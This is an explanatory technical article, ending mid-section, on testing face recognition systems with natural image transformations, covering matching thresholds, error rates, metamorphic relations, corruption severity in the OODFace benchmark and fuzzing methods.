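# Testing face recognition systems with natural image transformations

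## How face recognition decides, and what a robustness test checks

Face recognition software compares images of faces and decides whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border gates use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and investigators use it to try to identify unknown people. The best systems make very few mistakes on clean photographs but can do much worse on dim, blurred, tilted or noisy ones, even where a human viewer has no trouble. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, list an accuracy of 99.8% for the Chinese company Tencent's commercial service on a standard set of face pairs. When they added light random noise to the photographs, the service found no face in 48.9% of them.

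In a robustness test, the tester takes photographs that the system handles correctly, changes them in ways that could arise in ordinary use (natural transformations), and checks whether the system's decisions stay the same.

### From photograph to decision

The software runs five steps in order: detection, alignment, embedding, comparison and decision. A mistake in an early step affects every later one.

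The detector looks for a face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, commonly five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The alignment step then turns, scales and crops the picture to put these points in standard positions. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face in every later comparison. This process discards most of the original data. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values that is reduced to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to a single score.

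That score is usually the cosine similarity of two embeddings. For embeddings u and v,

S = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. With two numbers in place of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) states what developers want from the training photographs in these terms: high similarity within one person, low similarity between people.

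The system declares a match when the similarity score passes the decision threshold. Some systems, such as the one in *CipherFace* (2025), compute a distance instead and declare a match when it is below the threshold. In both cases, the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, as Patrick Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026). Grother works at NIST, the US standards agency, which benchmarks these algorithms.

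Thresholds vary between systems. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, uses 0.35, and *Drishti* uses 0.72, although both get their embeddings from an ArcFace network. The *Drishti* developers chose their threshold using only 200 pairs of photographs. Raw scores from different vendors are even harder to compare. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken some five years apart, through several algorithms. A score of 0.4118 from a 2025 algorithm was a strong match, while a higher score of 0.562 from a 2014 algorithm was a failed match. Readers can therefore learn very little from similarity scores reported without the threshold.

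### Verification, identification and the two error rates

Verification compares two images, for example to check whether a traveller is the person in a passport. Identification compares one image with a gallery and, as described in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), ranks the gallery by similarity. The owner then chooses which candidates to return. In Grother's example, the owner can either send a human reviewer up to eight candidates regardless of their scores or return only candidates that score above a threshold.

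Verification has two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Suppose a tester has 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs, and sets the threshold at 0.40. If 20 of the same-person pairs score below it, the FNMR is 2%. If 10 of the different-person pairs reach it, the FMR is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If the tester then raises the threshold to 0.50 without changing the model, 50 same-person pairs might fail and only one different-person pair might get through, which would raise the FNMR to 5% and lower the FMR to one in 100,000.

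Real operating points can be much stricter than this. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives a mid-table vendor's FNMR on border photographs as 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in a million, that algorithm rejects about one genuine pair in 93. A high threshold leaves genuine scores less room to fall, so the same model can look robust when tested at a lax threshold and fragile at the one its owner uses.

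A drop in the genuine score can make a gallery search fail even when verification still succeeds. A score that falls from 0.71 to 0.46 still passes verification at a threshold of 0.40, but in a gallery of millions, someone else may well score 0.50 and rank first. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore treats search error rates as functions of both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. Searches need their own robustness test because results for pairs can't be assumed to apply to them.

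### One photograph, progressively darkened

In this example, the system compares a new photograph of a woman with an older one on file. The tester darkens the new photograph by multiplying every pixel value by a factor c, which is the parameter of the transformation. A value of c = 1 leaves the photograph unchanged, and c = 0 turns it black. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.40.

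| Brightness factor c | Face found | Landmarks | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | yes | correct | 0.71 | match |
| 0.60 | yes | correct | 0.68 | match |
| 0.40 | yes | correct | 0.57 | match |
| 0.30 | yes | one eye misplaced | 0.33 | no match |
| 0.25 | yes | correct | 0.46 | match |
| 0.15 | yes | correct | 0.34 | no match |
| 0.05 | no | none | none | no decision |

At 0.15, every step runs as designed, but the crop holds so little detail that its embedding drifts away from the one on file and the score falls below the threshold. At 0.30, the error starts earlier, in the detector, which mistakes an eyebrow for an eye. The alignment step then tilts the crop to match, and the network embeds a crooked face. At 0.05, the detector finds no face, so there is nothing to compare.

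The recovery at 0.25 is deliberate. A system may fail on one image and still recognize a darker version of it, because a small change in the input can move a landmark in either direction.

The failures at 0.30 and 0.15 both produce low scores, so a tester with black-box access, who can send images and read outputs but not see the model, cannot tell them apart. A tester with access to the model can distinguish them by cropping the darkened photograph using the landmarks from the original. If the score recovers, alignment caused the failure. Some pipelines, including *Drishti*, also rescale the crop's pixel values to a standard mean and spread. This may undo part of a uniform darkening before the crop reaches the network, but the detector still has to work on the dark picture.

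Tests differ in how much of this pipeline they include. Kang and colleagues aligned their photographs before corrupting the crops, so their scores for open models exclude most detection and alignment errors. That omission could be large. *CipherFace* cites research that attributes up to 42% of a pipeline's overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment.

### The test as a formal statement

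*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives a general form for such tests. A transformation T takes an image x and a parameter c and returns the altered image T(x; c). The parameter comes from a stated range C, such as brightness factors from 0.25 to 1. A checker then passes or fails the system's output on the altered image.

In face verification the output belongs to a pair of images. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, write the system as a function h, which returns 1 if the inner product of the two embeddings exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. (For embeddings of length 1, the inner product is the cosine similarity.) Testers commonly alter only one image of the pair. With r for the reference photograph on file, the requirement is

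h(T(x; c), r) = h(x, r) for every c in C.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. A transformed image that breaks the rule is a violation.

Another version of the test is easier to pass. In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested four working face recognition applications by comparing each altered photograph with its own original and requiring a similarity of at least 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. This method needs only one photograph per person. But a photograph compared with itself has a cosine similarity of 1, whereas the unaltered pair in the table starts at 0.71, so an alteration can lower the similarity further before the test fails. Readers of a test report should check which comparison the tester made.

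The formula leaves two more choices to the tester. The first is how to count images for which h returns nothing because the detector found no face. Counting them as violations gives a different result from dropping them, so any report should include the rejection rate (the share of test cases with no decision). The second is which pairs to test. The relation also applies to pairs of different people, where a transformation should not turn a correct "no match" into a match. A test that uses only same-person pairs would miss these false matches. Grother shows that they do occur. Turning the head sideways raises both the FMR and the FNMR, and images of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores between different people.

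### Average, existence, absence

After defining T, C and the relation, a tester can ask what the system's average failure rate is over C, whether any c in C makes it fail, or whether it can be shown that none does. Testers sometimes answer one of these questions and let readers assume they have answered another.

Computing the average requires a weight for each setting. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct answer over a set of corruptions and the data, with weights meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. In the table, the system fails at one of the five settings from 0.25 upwards, which is a failure rate of 20% if all five are equally likely. If most real photographs are brighter than 0.40, the failure rate in use would be far lower.

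The single failure at c = 0.30 is enough to prove that the range from 0.25 to 1 contains a violation, and the tester can give the developer that image. A tester who had tried only 1.00, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25 would have missed the fault.

The absence of failures is the hardest to establish. Pei and colleagues call a system "locally safe" for an image if the check passes for every c in C, and "globally safe" if that holds for all images. Passing samples prove local safety only if they cover every distinct image the transformation can produce. This is feasible for some transformations, because pixel values are whole numbers and many settings of c round to the same image. Mathematical proofs about the model can also establish safety, though Zhang and Sun point out that such methods sometimes return "not sure".

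A system's average and worst-case results can differ widely. If a system is tested on 100 photographs at 100 brightness settings each, and fails exactly once per photograph, it passes 99% of the 10,000 tests. But its worst-case robustness, which Zhang and Sun measure as the share of inputs for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer, is zero.

### Where the right answer comes from

Testing at this scale is possible only because nobody has to label the altered images. Testing a program normally requires knowing the correct output, which is often difficult or impossible to obtain. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and a metamorphic relation avoids it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that sin(x) equals sin(π − x), and if the program returns two different values, something is wrong. *Metamorphic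 Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) makes the same point about images: a tester can confirm a violation without knowing the correct output for either input.

Darkening a photograph does not change who is in it, so the correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person stays the same after darkening. Zhu and colleagues relied on this to turn 200 photographs into 2,600 test cases by applying 13 automatic edits to each.

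In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) distinguish two requirements. Correctness-preservation compares accuracy before and after the images are altered, and needs true labels for the originals. Prediction-preservation checks only whether the answer stays the same, and needs no labels. A system can meet one and fail the other. In a small example from the paper, an image classifier was right on a third of the original photographs and a third of the brightened copies, so it met the first requirement. It failed the second because it changed its answer on one copy in six, compared with none of the least altered copies. Prediction-preservation can also miss errors, because a system that confuses two people in the original and in every copy still passes. Most face datasets include identity labels, and there is little reason not to use them when they exist.

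A transformed photograph keeps the original's label only while the person stays recognisable. At c = 0 every photograph is the same black rectangle, so the system should refuse to match it. Hu and colleagues set the limit by human performance. If a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. They measured the range of such changes with about 2,000 participants, who were asked to spot cars. Those ranges can't be assumed to apply to face recognition, because a viewer can often tell that a dark shape is a face without being able to tell whose.

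Changes unrelated to image quality can also make the label wrong. Zhu and colleagues' edits include adding glasses, making a woman look like a man and making a face look younger. A low score on some of those copies might be sensible. They also observe that a relation applies only under certain conditions. For example, adding glasses makes no sense as a test of a passport gate where travellers must take them off. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the limits of pose, light, blur and so on within which a system should work, and one of his examples allows only 5 degrees of sideways turn. A person can easily recognise a face turned by 15 degrees, but it lies outside that envelope. If the system rejects it, the relation has failed, but whether the owner should call that a defect depends on what the system is for.

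## Choosing the transformations and how strong to make them

Before generating any images, a tester has to choose the transformations T and a range C for each. Kang and colleagues chose 30 transformations for their benchmark. Twenty are corruptions of the picture, grouped into lighting and weather; sensor; movement; data and processing (mostly noise); and occlusion. The other ten alter the person's appearance: age, expression, head pose, and accessories or makeup. Each transformation has five levels of severity, so one photograph yields 150 altered copies. The benchmark is a useful example because its parameters are public and some of them do not fit the published results.

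### The families and their parameters

The table gives the usual formulas for nine corruptions and the values Kang and colleagues list for their mildest and strongest levels. A pixel value x ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Corruption | Effect on the picture | Parameter | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x + b | b, amount added | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | m + c(x − m), where m is the mean | c, contrast kept | 0.4 | 0.05 |
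| Defocus blur | averages each pixel over a disc | radius in pixels | 3 | 10 |
| Gaussian noise | x + n, with n from a normal distribution | standard deviation of n | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Poisson(kx)/k | k, photons at full brightness | 60 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | turns some values to 0 or 1 | share of values | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| JPEG compression | discards fine detail | quality setting | 25 | 7 |
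| Pixelation | shrinks the picture, then enlarges it | fraction of width kept | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Random occlusion | covers parts with ellipses | share of area | 5% | 25% |

The values in the brightness row seem to be amounts added to the brightness, although Kang and colleagues write that low values darken the picture. The models do best at level 1, where the value is 0.1, and get worse as the value rises. If 0.1 were a multiplying factor, level 1 would be nearly black and the hardest level. If the values are added, the benchmark tests overexposed photographs and has no plainly underexposed ones.

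Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, where the weight at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). Software limits this average to a square called the kernel. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses a kernel 2⌈3σ⌉ + 1 pixels wide, or 49 by 49 pixels for σ = 8. A smaller kernel gives a weaker blur at the same σ, so a test report should state both σ and the kernel size.

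Light blur often makes almost no difference. In examples from *TransFIRA+* (2026), which predicts how recognisable a face image is, light Gaussian blur changed the recognisability score by less than 0.01, and in one case raised it from 0.762 to 0.770. Stronger blur lowered the score, but the pattern of decline differed from person to person, so a tester who tries only a few people can easily misjudge how much blur is harmless.

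The position of an occlusion can matter as much as its area. Kang and colleagues place their ellipses at random. *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (2021) instead uses 68 facial landmarks to cover one of seven regions, such as the eyes, the nose or the area under a protective mask. With the eyes covered, a ResNet50 model scored 52% on one group of photographs, close to guessing, while ArcFace scored 96% on the same group. Random ellipses would make that difference harder to detect, because many of them land on a cheek or the forehead.

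Rotation by an angle θ moves the point (u, v) to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ), and scaling by s moves it to (su, sv). Neither is among the 20 corruptions, although people often tilt their phones. The benchmark's "rotation" is a turn of the head to the left or right, which no formula for moving pixels can produce. Kang and colleagues used generative networks for this and for changes in age and expression.

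### What a severity level means

The five levels come from ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applied 15 corruptions to photographs of everyday objects. Kang and colleagues follow its scheme and generate most of their corruptions with the imagecorruptions software library. Settings that suit one kind of picture can be far too strong or weak for another. A defocus radius of 10 pixels spreads each point over a disc about 20 pixels wide, which is more than half the distance between the eyes in a 112-pixel face crop, where they are about 35 pixels apart. Testers can avoid this problem by specifying blur as a fraction of the eye distance.

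A higher level number may not even mean a stronger transformation. The saturation settings run 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5, 20, so the first two levels reduce colour and the last three increase it. The five makeup levels are different styles, from Japanese to smoky-eyes, and AdaFace, the best open model in the benchmark, scored highest on the one labelled most severe.

Published parameters can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues list the density of their mildest salt-and-pepper noise as 0.01% of pixels, or about six pixels in a 250 by 250 photograph. They report that this noise cut one model's accuracy from 98.2% to 77.0%, yet the same model scored 91.3% when impulse noise replaced 3% of the values. The listed density is almost certainly a mistake, so anyone who copied it would not be reproducing their test.

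Describing the strength in words can be just as misleading. Kang and colleagues report that TopoFR, a recent open model, had an accuracy of 82.2% under "light" Gaussian noise, but that is its average over all five levels. At level 1 its accuracy was 99.4%. The 48.9% of images in which Tencent's service found no face also matches the benchmark's overall row for Gaussian noise, so that figure probably includes very heavy noise too.

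Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, address this by measuring how far each level changes the picture. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and altered pixel values. Ignoring values clipped at black or white, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 gives about 22 decibels, and 0.38 gives about 8. Becker and colleagues add SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts. They found that levels were unevenly spaced on these measures, and that two programs' "Gaussian blur" at the same level could differ in strength.

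They treat the measures as descriptions of distortion, not predictions of difficulty. The distinction matters a great deal for faces, because a black patch over the eyes can produce the same PSNR as a patch of the same size over the background. Their experiments were on object detection, so they offer no limits that a face tester could adopt.

Becker and colleagues also classify each degradation by its cause and its visible effect. The cause is a stage in producing the image: the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing and compression, or the file transfer. There are eleven effects, including noise, blur and occlusion. Kang and colleagues mix the two classifications. They attribute shot noise to photon counting in the camera, but group it with JPEG compression under data and processing, and report that category as the most damaging. In their results, the damage comes from the noise,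 while JPEG compression lowers the strongest models' scores by about half a point or less. A system owner who read only the category name might fix the file handling when the problem is in the camera.

The causal order also helps when combining changes. A photograph taken in dim light often has both motion blur and sensor noise. To simulate this, a tester should darken the scene, blur it, add noise and compress the file, in that order. Blurring the image after adding noise would smooth the noise away.

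### Setting the range

The best guide is the camera that the system will use. At a door, for example, the owner can log head angles and the number of pixels between the eyes, and can measure noise by photographing a plain grey card in the worst expected light. If the pixel values in that photograph have a standard deviation of 0.03, even level 1 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise is more than twice as strong as the worst noise expected from that camera. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a report by the US National Academies, states that any accuracy measurement must come with an account of how the photographs were acquired. Test results should likewise come with an account of how the range of severities was chosen.

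Without camera data, a tester can ask how much change people tolerate. Nakamura (2025), in *Transformation Tolerance of Facial Recognition Technology and Informative Evaluation Metrics*, an MIT thesis, measured five face recognition models across a range of Gaussian blur strengths, with variations in colour. Nakamura fitted an s-curve to the results. For a test with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, one common form is

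P(σ) = 0.5 + (P₀ − 0.5) / (1 + exp(k(σ − σ₅₀)))

where P₀ is the accuracy at low blur, σ₅₀ is the blur at which half the advantage over guessing has gone, and k sets how steeply accuracy falls. The curve tells an owner how much blur a model can take, which a single average over five levels conceals.

Blur had a significant effect on all five of Nakamura's models, but colour had no significant effect on any of them. Verma's earlier thesis, *Transformation Tolerance and Demographic Robustness of Machine-based Face Recognition Systems*, cites studies in which natural colour was important for recognition, so a tester should not assume that people and models depend on the same cues. Nakamura's best models did better at low blur than people had in earlier experiments, but people did better than all five models at high blur. High blur is therefore a good place to look for violations, because people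 can still recognise the faces and the models cannot. The exact blur level at which people start to do better is less certain, because the human results came from separate experiments.

Human performance also depends on the task, including whether people know the faces. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested people and six commercial networks on four sets of difficult face pairs. People got about 70% right on average. The best network made six errors in 700 trials, one of them because it found no face. One set showed video bloggers, chosen because the participants were unlikely to know them. People recognise friends and celebrities far better than strangers, so a range of transformation strengths based on famous faces would be too generous for a border officer comparing strangers.

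Pairs that are difficult for people tend to be difficult for networks too, but the agreement is only partial. For same-person pairs, the networks' similarity scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with each other and 0.41 with human accuracy. For different-person pairs, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.27. A limit set by human viewers is therefore only a rough guide to which individual photographs will be hard for a network.

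For a face test, viewers should judge the same pairs as the system at each severity, and the tester should look for a drop from their accuracy on the unaltered pairs. Measuring that drop takes many judgements, because if viewers start at 70% and guessing gives 50%, their accuracy can fall only 20 points before it reaches chance. The standard error is nearly 5 points with 100 independent judgements and about 1.5 points with 1,000.

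Kang and colleagues write that they adjusted the severities to keep faces recognisable to people, but the appendices they cite for the procedure list parameters and editing tools and don't describe any trial with viewers. Their strongest contrast setting compresses the whole range of grey into about 13 of the usual 256 shades. At that setting, a model called ArcFace-IR scored 54.7%, little better than guessing, while AdaFace scored 98.4%. The file evidently still contains the information AdaFace needs, but that does not establish that a person could see it. Dropping this one level would raise ArcFace-IR's average for contrast from 89.2% to 97.9%, so most of its reported loss of accuracy comes from a severity at which people may not be able to recognise the faces.

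Some changes need a condition as well as a range. The tester writes a rule A(x, c) that is true when the change makes sense for photograph x in the intended use, and generates T(x; c) only then. At the passport gate, the rule would exclude adding glasses and making the person look younger in the live photograph than in the passport, and it would limit ageing to the passport's period of validity. The rule also has to specify which image of the pair changes. *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* distorts only the new photograph, to imitate comparing a poor capture with a good one on file.

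### Before or after alignment

Altering the finished crop, as Kang and colleagues did for their open models, leaves the face detector untested. It also changes the strength of the test. Suppose a face fills 448 by 448 pixels of a photograph, and the alignment step shrinks it to 112 by 112 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. Averaging 16 independent values divides their standard deviation by 4, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the photograph falls to 0.02 in the crop. A blur of σ = 8 pixels becomes σ = 2. Applying the original amounts directly to the crop therefore makes the network's task much harder than it would be in use.

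Leaving out the detector causes the opposite problem with rotation. In the full system, if the detector marks the eyes correctly, the alignment step turns a tilted face upright, and the network receives almost the same crop as before. Rotating the finished crop gives the network a crooked face that a working pipeline would have straightened, so failures on such crops are not evidence of how the system handles ordinary tilted photographs.

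Testers should therefore alter the original photograph and run every step again. If they have only aligned faces, they can imitate detector errors by moving the landmarks. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) adds a separate random shift to each eye position, with standard deviations from 1 to 9 pixels, and realigns the face from the shifted points. Because the eyes move separately, this produces errors of position, angle and scale together. But it can't show how often a particular detector would make such errors on a noisy or dark photograph.

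### Edits that alter the identity

Editing a person's face can change whether it should still match other photographs of that person. Hancock and colleagues tested this with PsychoMorph, a program that computes the difference in shape and colour between two average faces, such as an average man and an average woman, and adds it to a photograph. They then used the six commercial networks to compare the edited face with another, unaltered photograph of the same person.

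Five of the networks matched at least 88% of the faces after a change of apparent sex, in either direction. The sixth matched 43% of men made to look like women and 30% of women made to look like men. After a change of apparent race, match rates ranged from 0 to 76%. Human viewers would take many of these pairs for different people. The network that did best on the unedited pairs also accepted the most edited ones. The vendors' thresholds may explain part of the variation, since the strictest network also rejected many unedited pairs of the same person.

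Hancock and colleagues do not call the matches wrong, because the underlying face is the same. A tester has to decide what the system should do before counting either answer as a violation. Small edits require the same decision. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024) found in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* that changing the spacing between facial features altered the networks' representations more than replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's. An editing tool that slightly changes a face's proportions could therefore lower the score even when the person still looks familiar.

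The appearance results in Kang and colleagues' benchmark show signs of a fault of this kind. Kang and colleagues edited age, mouth and head pose with a method called PTI, and the eyes with GANSpace. Both methods must rebuild the photograph inside a generative network before they can change it. The researchers added makeup and accessories with two other tools. The table compares the mildest level of each of the eight PTI and GANSpace edits with the mildest makeup.

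| Model | Clean photographs | Eight PTI and GANSpace edits | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 96.79–96.86% | 99.67% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 96.55–96.67% | 99.57% |
| FaceNet | 99.23% | 96.00–96.22% | 98.30% |
| SphereFace | 98.20% | 94.95–95.22% | 96.62% |

At their mildest settings, opening a mouth, ageing a face and turning a head each lower accuracy by about three percentage points, or about 180 of the 6,000 pairs. The loss is almost the same for weak and strong models, and the commercial services from Tencent and Aliyun also lose about three points. The editing process probably causes most of this loss. If the editor had made every face slightly harder to recognise, the weaker models should have lost more accuracy, so a fixed set of badly edited photographs seems likelier. Confirming this would require examining the images.

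Some edits barely get harder as their severity increases. AdaFace scores only 0.08 points lower on the strongest left turn of the head, which Kang and colleagues describe as a full side view, than on the mildest. Real side views are much harder. SphereFace scores 98.2% on the benchmark's ordinary photographs and 94.6% on the strongest generated left turn, but only 79.8% on a dataset that compares frontal faces with profiles. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the generated heads probably fall well short of a full side view.

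The fault affects Kang and colleagues' conclusion that age does the most harm and accessories the least. If the initial three-point loss comes from the editor, AdaFace loses about 1.1 further points from making a face younger at the strongest level, compared with 1.4 from a generated fringe and reflective glasses.

They defend the edits in an appendix by comparing four models on artificially aged photographs and on real ones from AgeDB, a dataset of people at different ages. Accuracy was 96.1–96.6% on the artificial images and 94.0–97.0% on the real ones. But the two sets contain different people in different photographs, and similar accuracy can have different causes. All eight real-image figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of only about 200 pairs and a standard error of around 1.5 points. On the real images, all four models also did 1.5 to 2 points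 worse on young faces than on old ones, while on the artificial images the difference was less than 0.3 points. The comparison does not cover expression or pose.

A simple control would mostly separate the editor's own effect on recognition from the effect of the intended change. The tester passes each photograph through the editor with the edit strength set to zero, then runs the recognition test. Any drop in accuracy compared with the original photographs comes from the editor, so the tester can use the zero-strength result as the baseline for measuring the effect of ageing or turning the head.

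### Flat filters and three-dimensional rendering

Generative editing is one way to make changes that a filter can't. Another is to build a three-dimensional model of the head and photograph it with a simulated camera. A brightness filter changes every pixel by the same rule, but real light depends on the shape of the face. In the simplest rendering model, a point on the skin has brightness

I = ρ · max(0, n · l)

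where ρ is how much light the skin reflects, n is the direction the skin faces and l is the direction of the lamp, both with length 1. Moving the lamp to one side darkens the far cheek and leaves the near one bright. With cast shadows added, the nose can darken part of the face as well.

Distance also affects how realistic a transformation is. Becker and colleagues point out that defocus depends on aperture, depth and focus, whereas a typical filter blurs the nose and ears equally. Moving a camera closer makes the nose look bigger relative to the ears, and enlarging a photograph doesn't reproduce this effect. Hancock and colleagues note that two of their average faces look different partly because the photographs were taken from different distances.

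A renderer lets the tester set the head angle, lighting and camera distance exactly while the shape of the head stays fixed, which avoids the gradual change of identity that can occur in a generative editor. However, skin, hair and eyes may look artificial, and building an accurate model of each person takes far more work than running a filter. For the zero-edit control, the tester renders the head in the pose and lighting of a real photograph and compares the scores of the two images before changing anything. A 2D image filter is usually enough for sensor noise and compression, which arise after light has reached the camera.

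## Generating test images by random and continuous fuzzing

Fuzzing means running software on many automatically altered inputs to find failures. A traditional fuzzer changes inputs at random and checks only whether the program crashes. Zhu and colleagues consider purely random data a poor fit for inputs as complicated as faces, and random pixels almost never form a face. A fuzzer for face recognition therefore starts from real photographs, applies natural transformations within ranges the tester chooses, and checks whether a metamorphic relation holds.

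### The basic loop

The tester needs a set of photograph pairs that the system judges correctly, a list of transformations with their ranges, and the system's decision threshold. The fuzzer then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a pair of photographs at random.
2. Pick a transformation that makes sense for this pair.
3. Draw a parameter value from the transformation's range.
4. Alter one photograph of the pair and run the whole system.
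5. Compare the new decision with the decision on the unaltered pair. If the system returns no decision, record a rejection.
6. If the decision has changed, save the case.
7. Look for the mildest setting at which the saved case still fails.

A saved case should include both photographs, the transformation, its parameter, the score, the threshold and the system version. It should also include the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, so that the tester can recreate the same noise pattern. It is safest to keep the altered image file too, because a new version of an image library may produce slightly different pixels from the same settings.

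In this example, the scores are invented and the match threshold is 0.40. Two photographs of one man score 0.66. The fuzzer darkens one photograph slightly (0.64), then blurs the original slightly (0.57), and the pair still matches both times. On its third draw, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.064, and the match fails. It then narrows down the weakest noise that breaks the match by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the strongest noise known to pass and the weakest known to fail.

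| Test | Noise | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pair | 0 | 0.66 | match |
| Random draw | 0.064 | 0.33 | no match |
| Midpoint 1 | 0.032 | 0.53 | match |
| Midpoint 2 | 0.048 | 0.42 | match |
| Midpoint 3 | 0.056 | 0.37 | no match |
| Midpoint 4 | 0.052 | 0.39 | no match |
| Midpoint 5 | 0.050 | 0.41 | match |

Each test halves the gap, so five tests shrink it from 0.064 to 0.002. The tester can then report that this pair passes at 0.050 and fails at 0.052. The tests must all use the same noise pattern, multiplied by different amounts, because with a new pattern each time the score could cross the threshold by chance.

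Halving finds one boundary between passing and failing, but a milder one may exist. The woman's photograph in the earlier darkening example failed at brightness factors of 0.30 and 0.15 but passed at 0.25. A fuzzer that started from the failure at 0.15 could report a boundary just below 0.25 without ever testing 0.30. A few extra queries at settings milder than the reported boundary are therefore worthwhile.

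### Drawing the settings

The simplest fuzzer draws every setting in the range with equal probability. The alternative, which Zhu and colleagues call usage-based testing, draws settings as often as they occur in use, using probabilities taken from profiles of users' inputs.

The two methods can give very different failure rates for the same system. Suppose a system fails on 20% of photographs with a brightness factor below 0.40 and on 1% of the rest. If the fuzzer draws brightness factors uniformly from 0.25 to 1, a fifth of its tests fall below 0.40 and the overall failure rate is 4.8%. If only 5% of the owner's real photographs are that dark, usage-weighted sampling gives a rate of about 2%. But in 1,000 tests it would find only about 10 failures on dark photographs, compared with 40 for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling is therefore better for finding faults, while usage-weighted sampling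 is better for estimating how often users will meet them.

A tester can get both from one run by sampling uniformly and weighting the results afterwards. Each result gets the weight

w(c) = p_use(c) / p_test(c)

where p_use(c) is how often the setting occurs in use and p_test(c) is how often the fuzzer draws it. The weighted share of failures then estimates the failure rate in use.

What "uniform" means also depends on how the tester writes the parameter. Shot noise gets stronger as the photon count k falls. If the fuzzer draws k uniformly between 3 and 60, only 12% of its tests have k below 10, where the noise is heaviest. If it draws the logarithm of k uniformly, 40% do. Either choice is acceptable, but readers need to know which one the tester used, not just that the settings were random.

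### Chains of transformations

Real photographs often have several defects at once, so a fuzzer should also apply transformations in sequence. In *Morphy*, Zhu, Bayley and colleagues (2019) describe a testing tool in which an image made by one transformation is a first-order mutant, and an image made by transforming that mutant is a second-order mutant. Twenty corruptions give 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples for each photograph, not counting different severities.

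Combinatorial testing limits the number of test cases by requiring only that every pair of transformations appear together in at least one test. In ordinary software, one long test can cover many pairs, but a chain of 20 corruptions would leave no recognisable face in a photograph. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the order of face transformations often doesn't matter, which would reduce the number of cases. That may hold for adding glasses and changing hair colour, but order does matter for blur and noise.

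In *DeepEvolution*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) use a more cautious rule. They apply a sequence of pixel-value changes, such as contrast, brightness and blur, and then at most one geometric change, such as a rotation. They reason that stacking geometric changes would make meaningless images more likely. They also discard any image whose structural similarity (SSIM) to the original falls below a manually set limit.

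The tester should limit the whole chain of transformations as well as each step. Two Gaussian blurs of widths σ₁ and σ₂ have the same effect as one blur of width √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so blurs of 3 and 4 pixels together equal a blur of 5 pixels. If the agreed limit is 4 pixels, the chain exceeds it even though each step is within it.

When a chain causes a failure, the fuzzer can shorten it by removing one step at a time and putting back any step whose removal makes the system pass. It can then weaken the remaining steps. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) instead builds combinations up, testing four geometric changes to images of handwritten digits separately, then two, three and all four together. This makes it easier to see whether a combination does more harm than its parts.

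### Datamorphic testing of four face recognition systems

Zhu and colleagues put these ideas into a general framework and tried it on working face recognition software. They define a *datamorphism* as a transformation that makes new test data from existing test data. It takes k inputs and a parameter and returns one new input if an applicability condition holds. For example, k is 1 for adding glasses and 2 for blending two photographs. The original inputs are *seeds* and the new ones are *mutants*. A *metamorphism* is a metamorphic relation between the system's outputs on seeds and on mutants. A test framework is a triple (S, D, M) of seeds, datamorphisms and metamorphisms.

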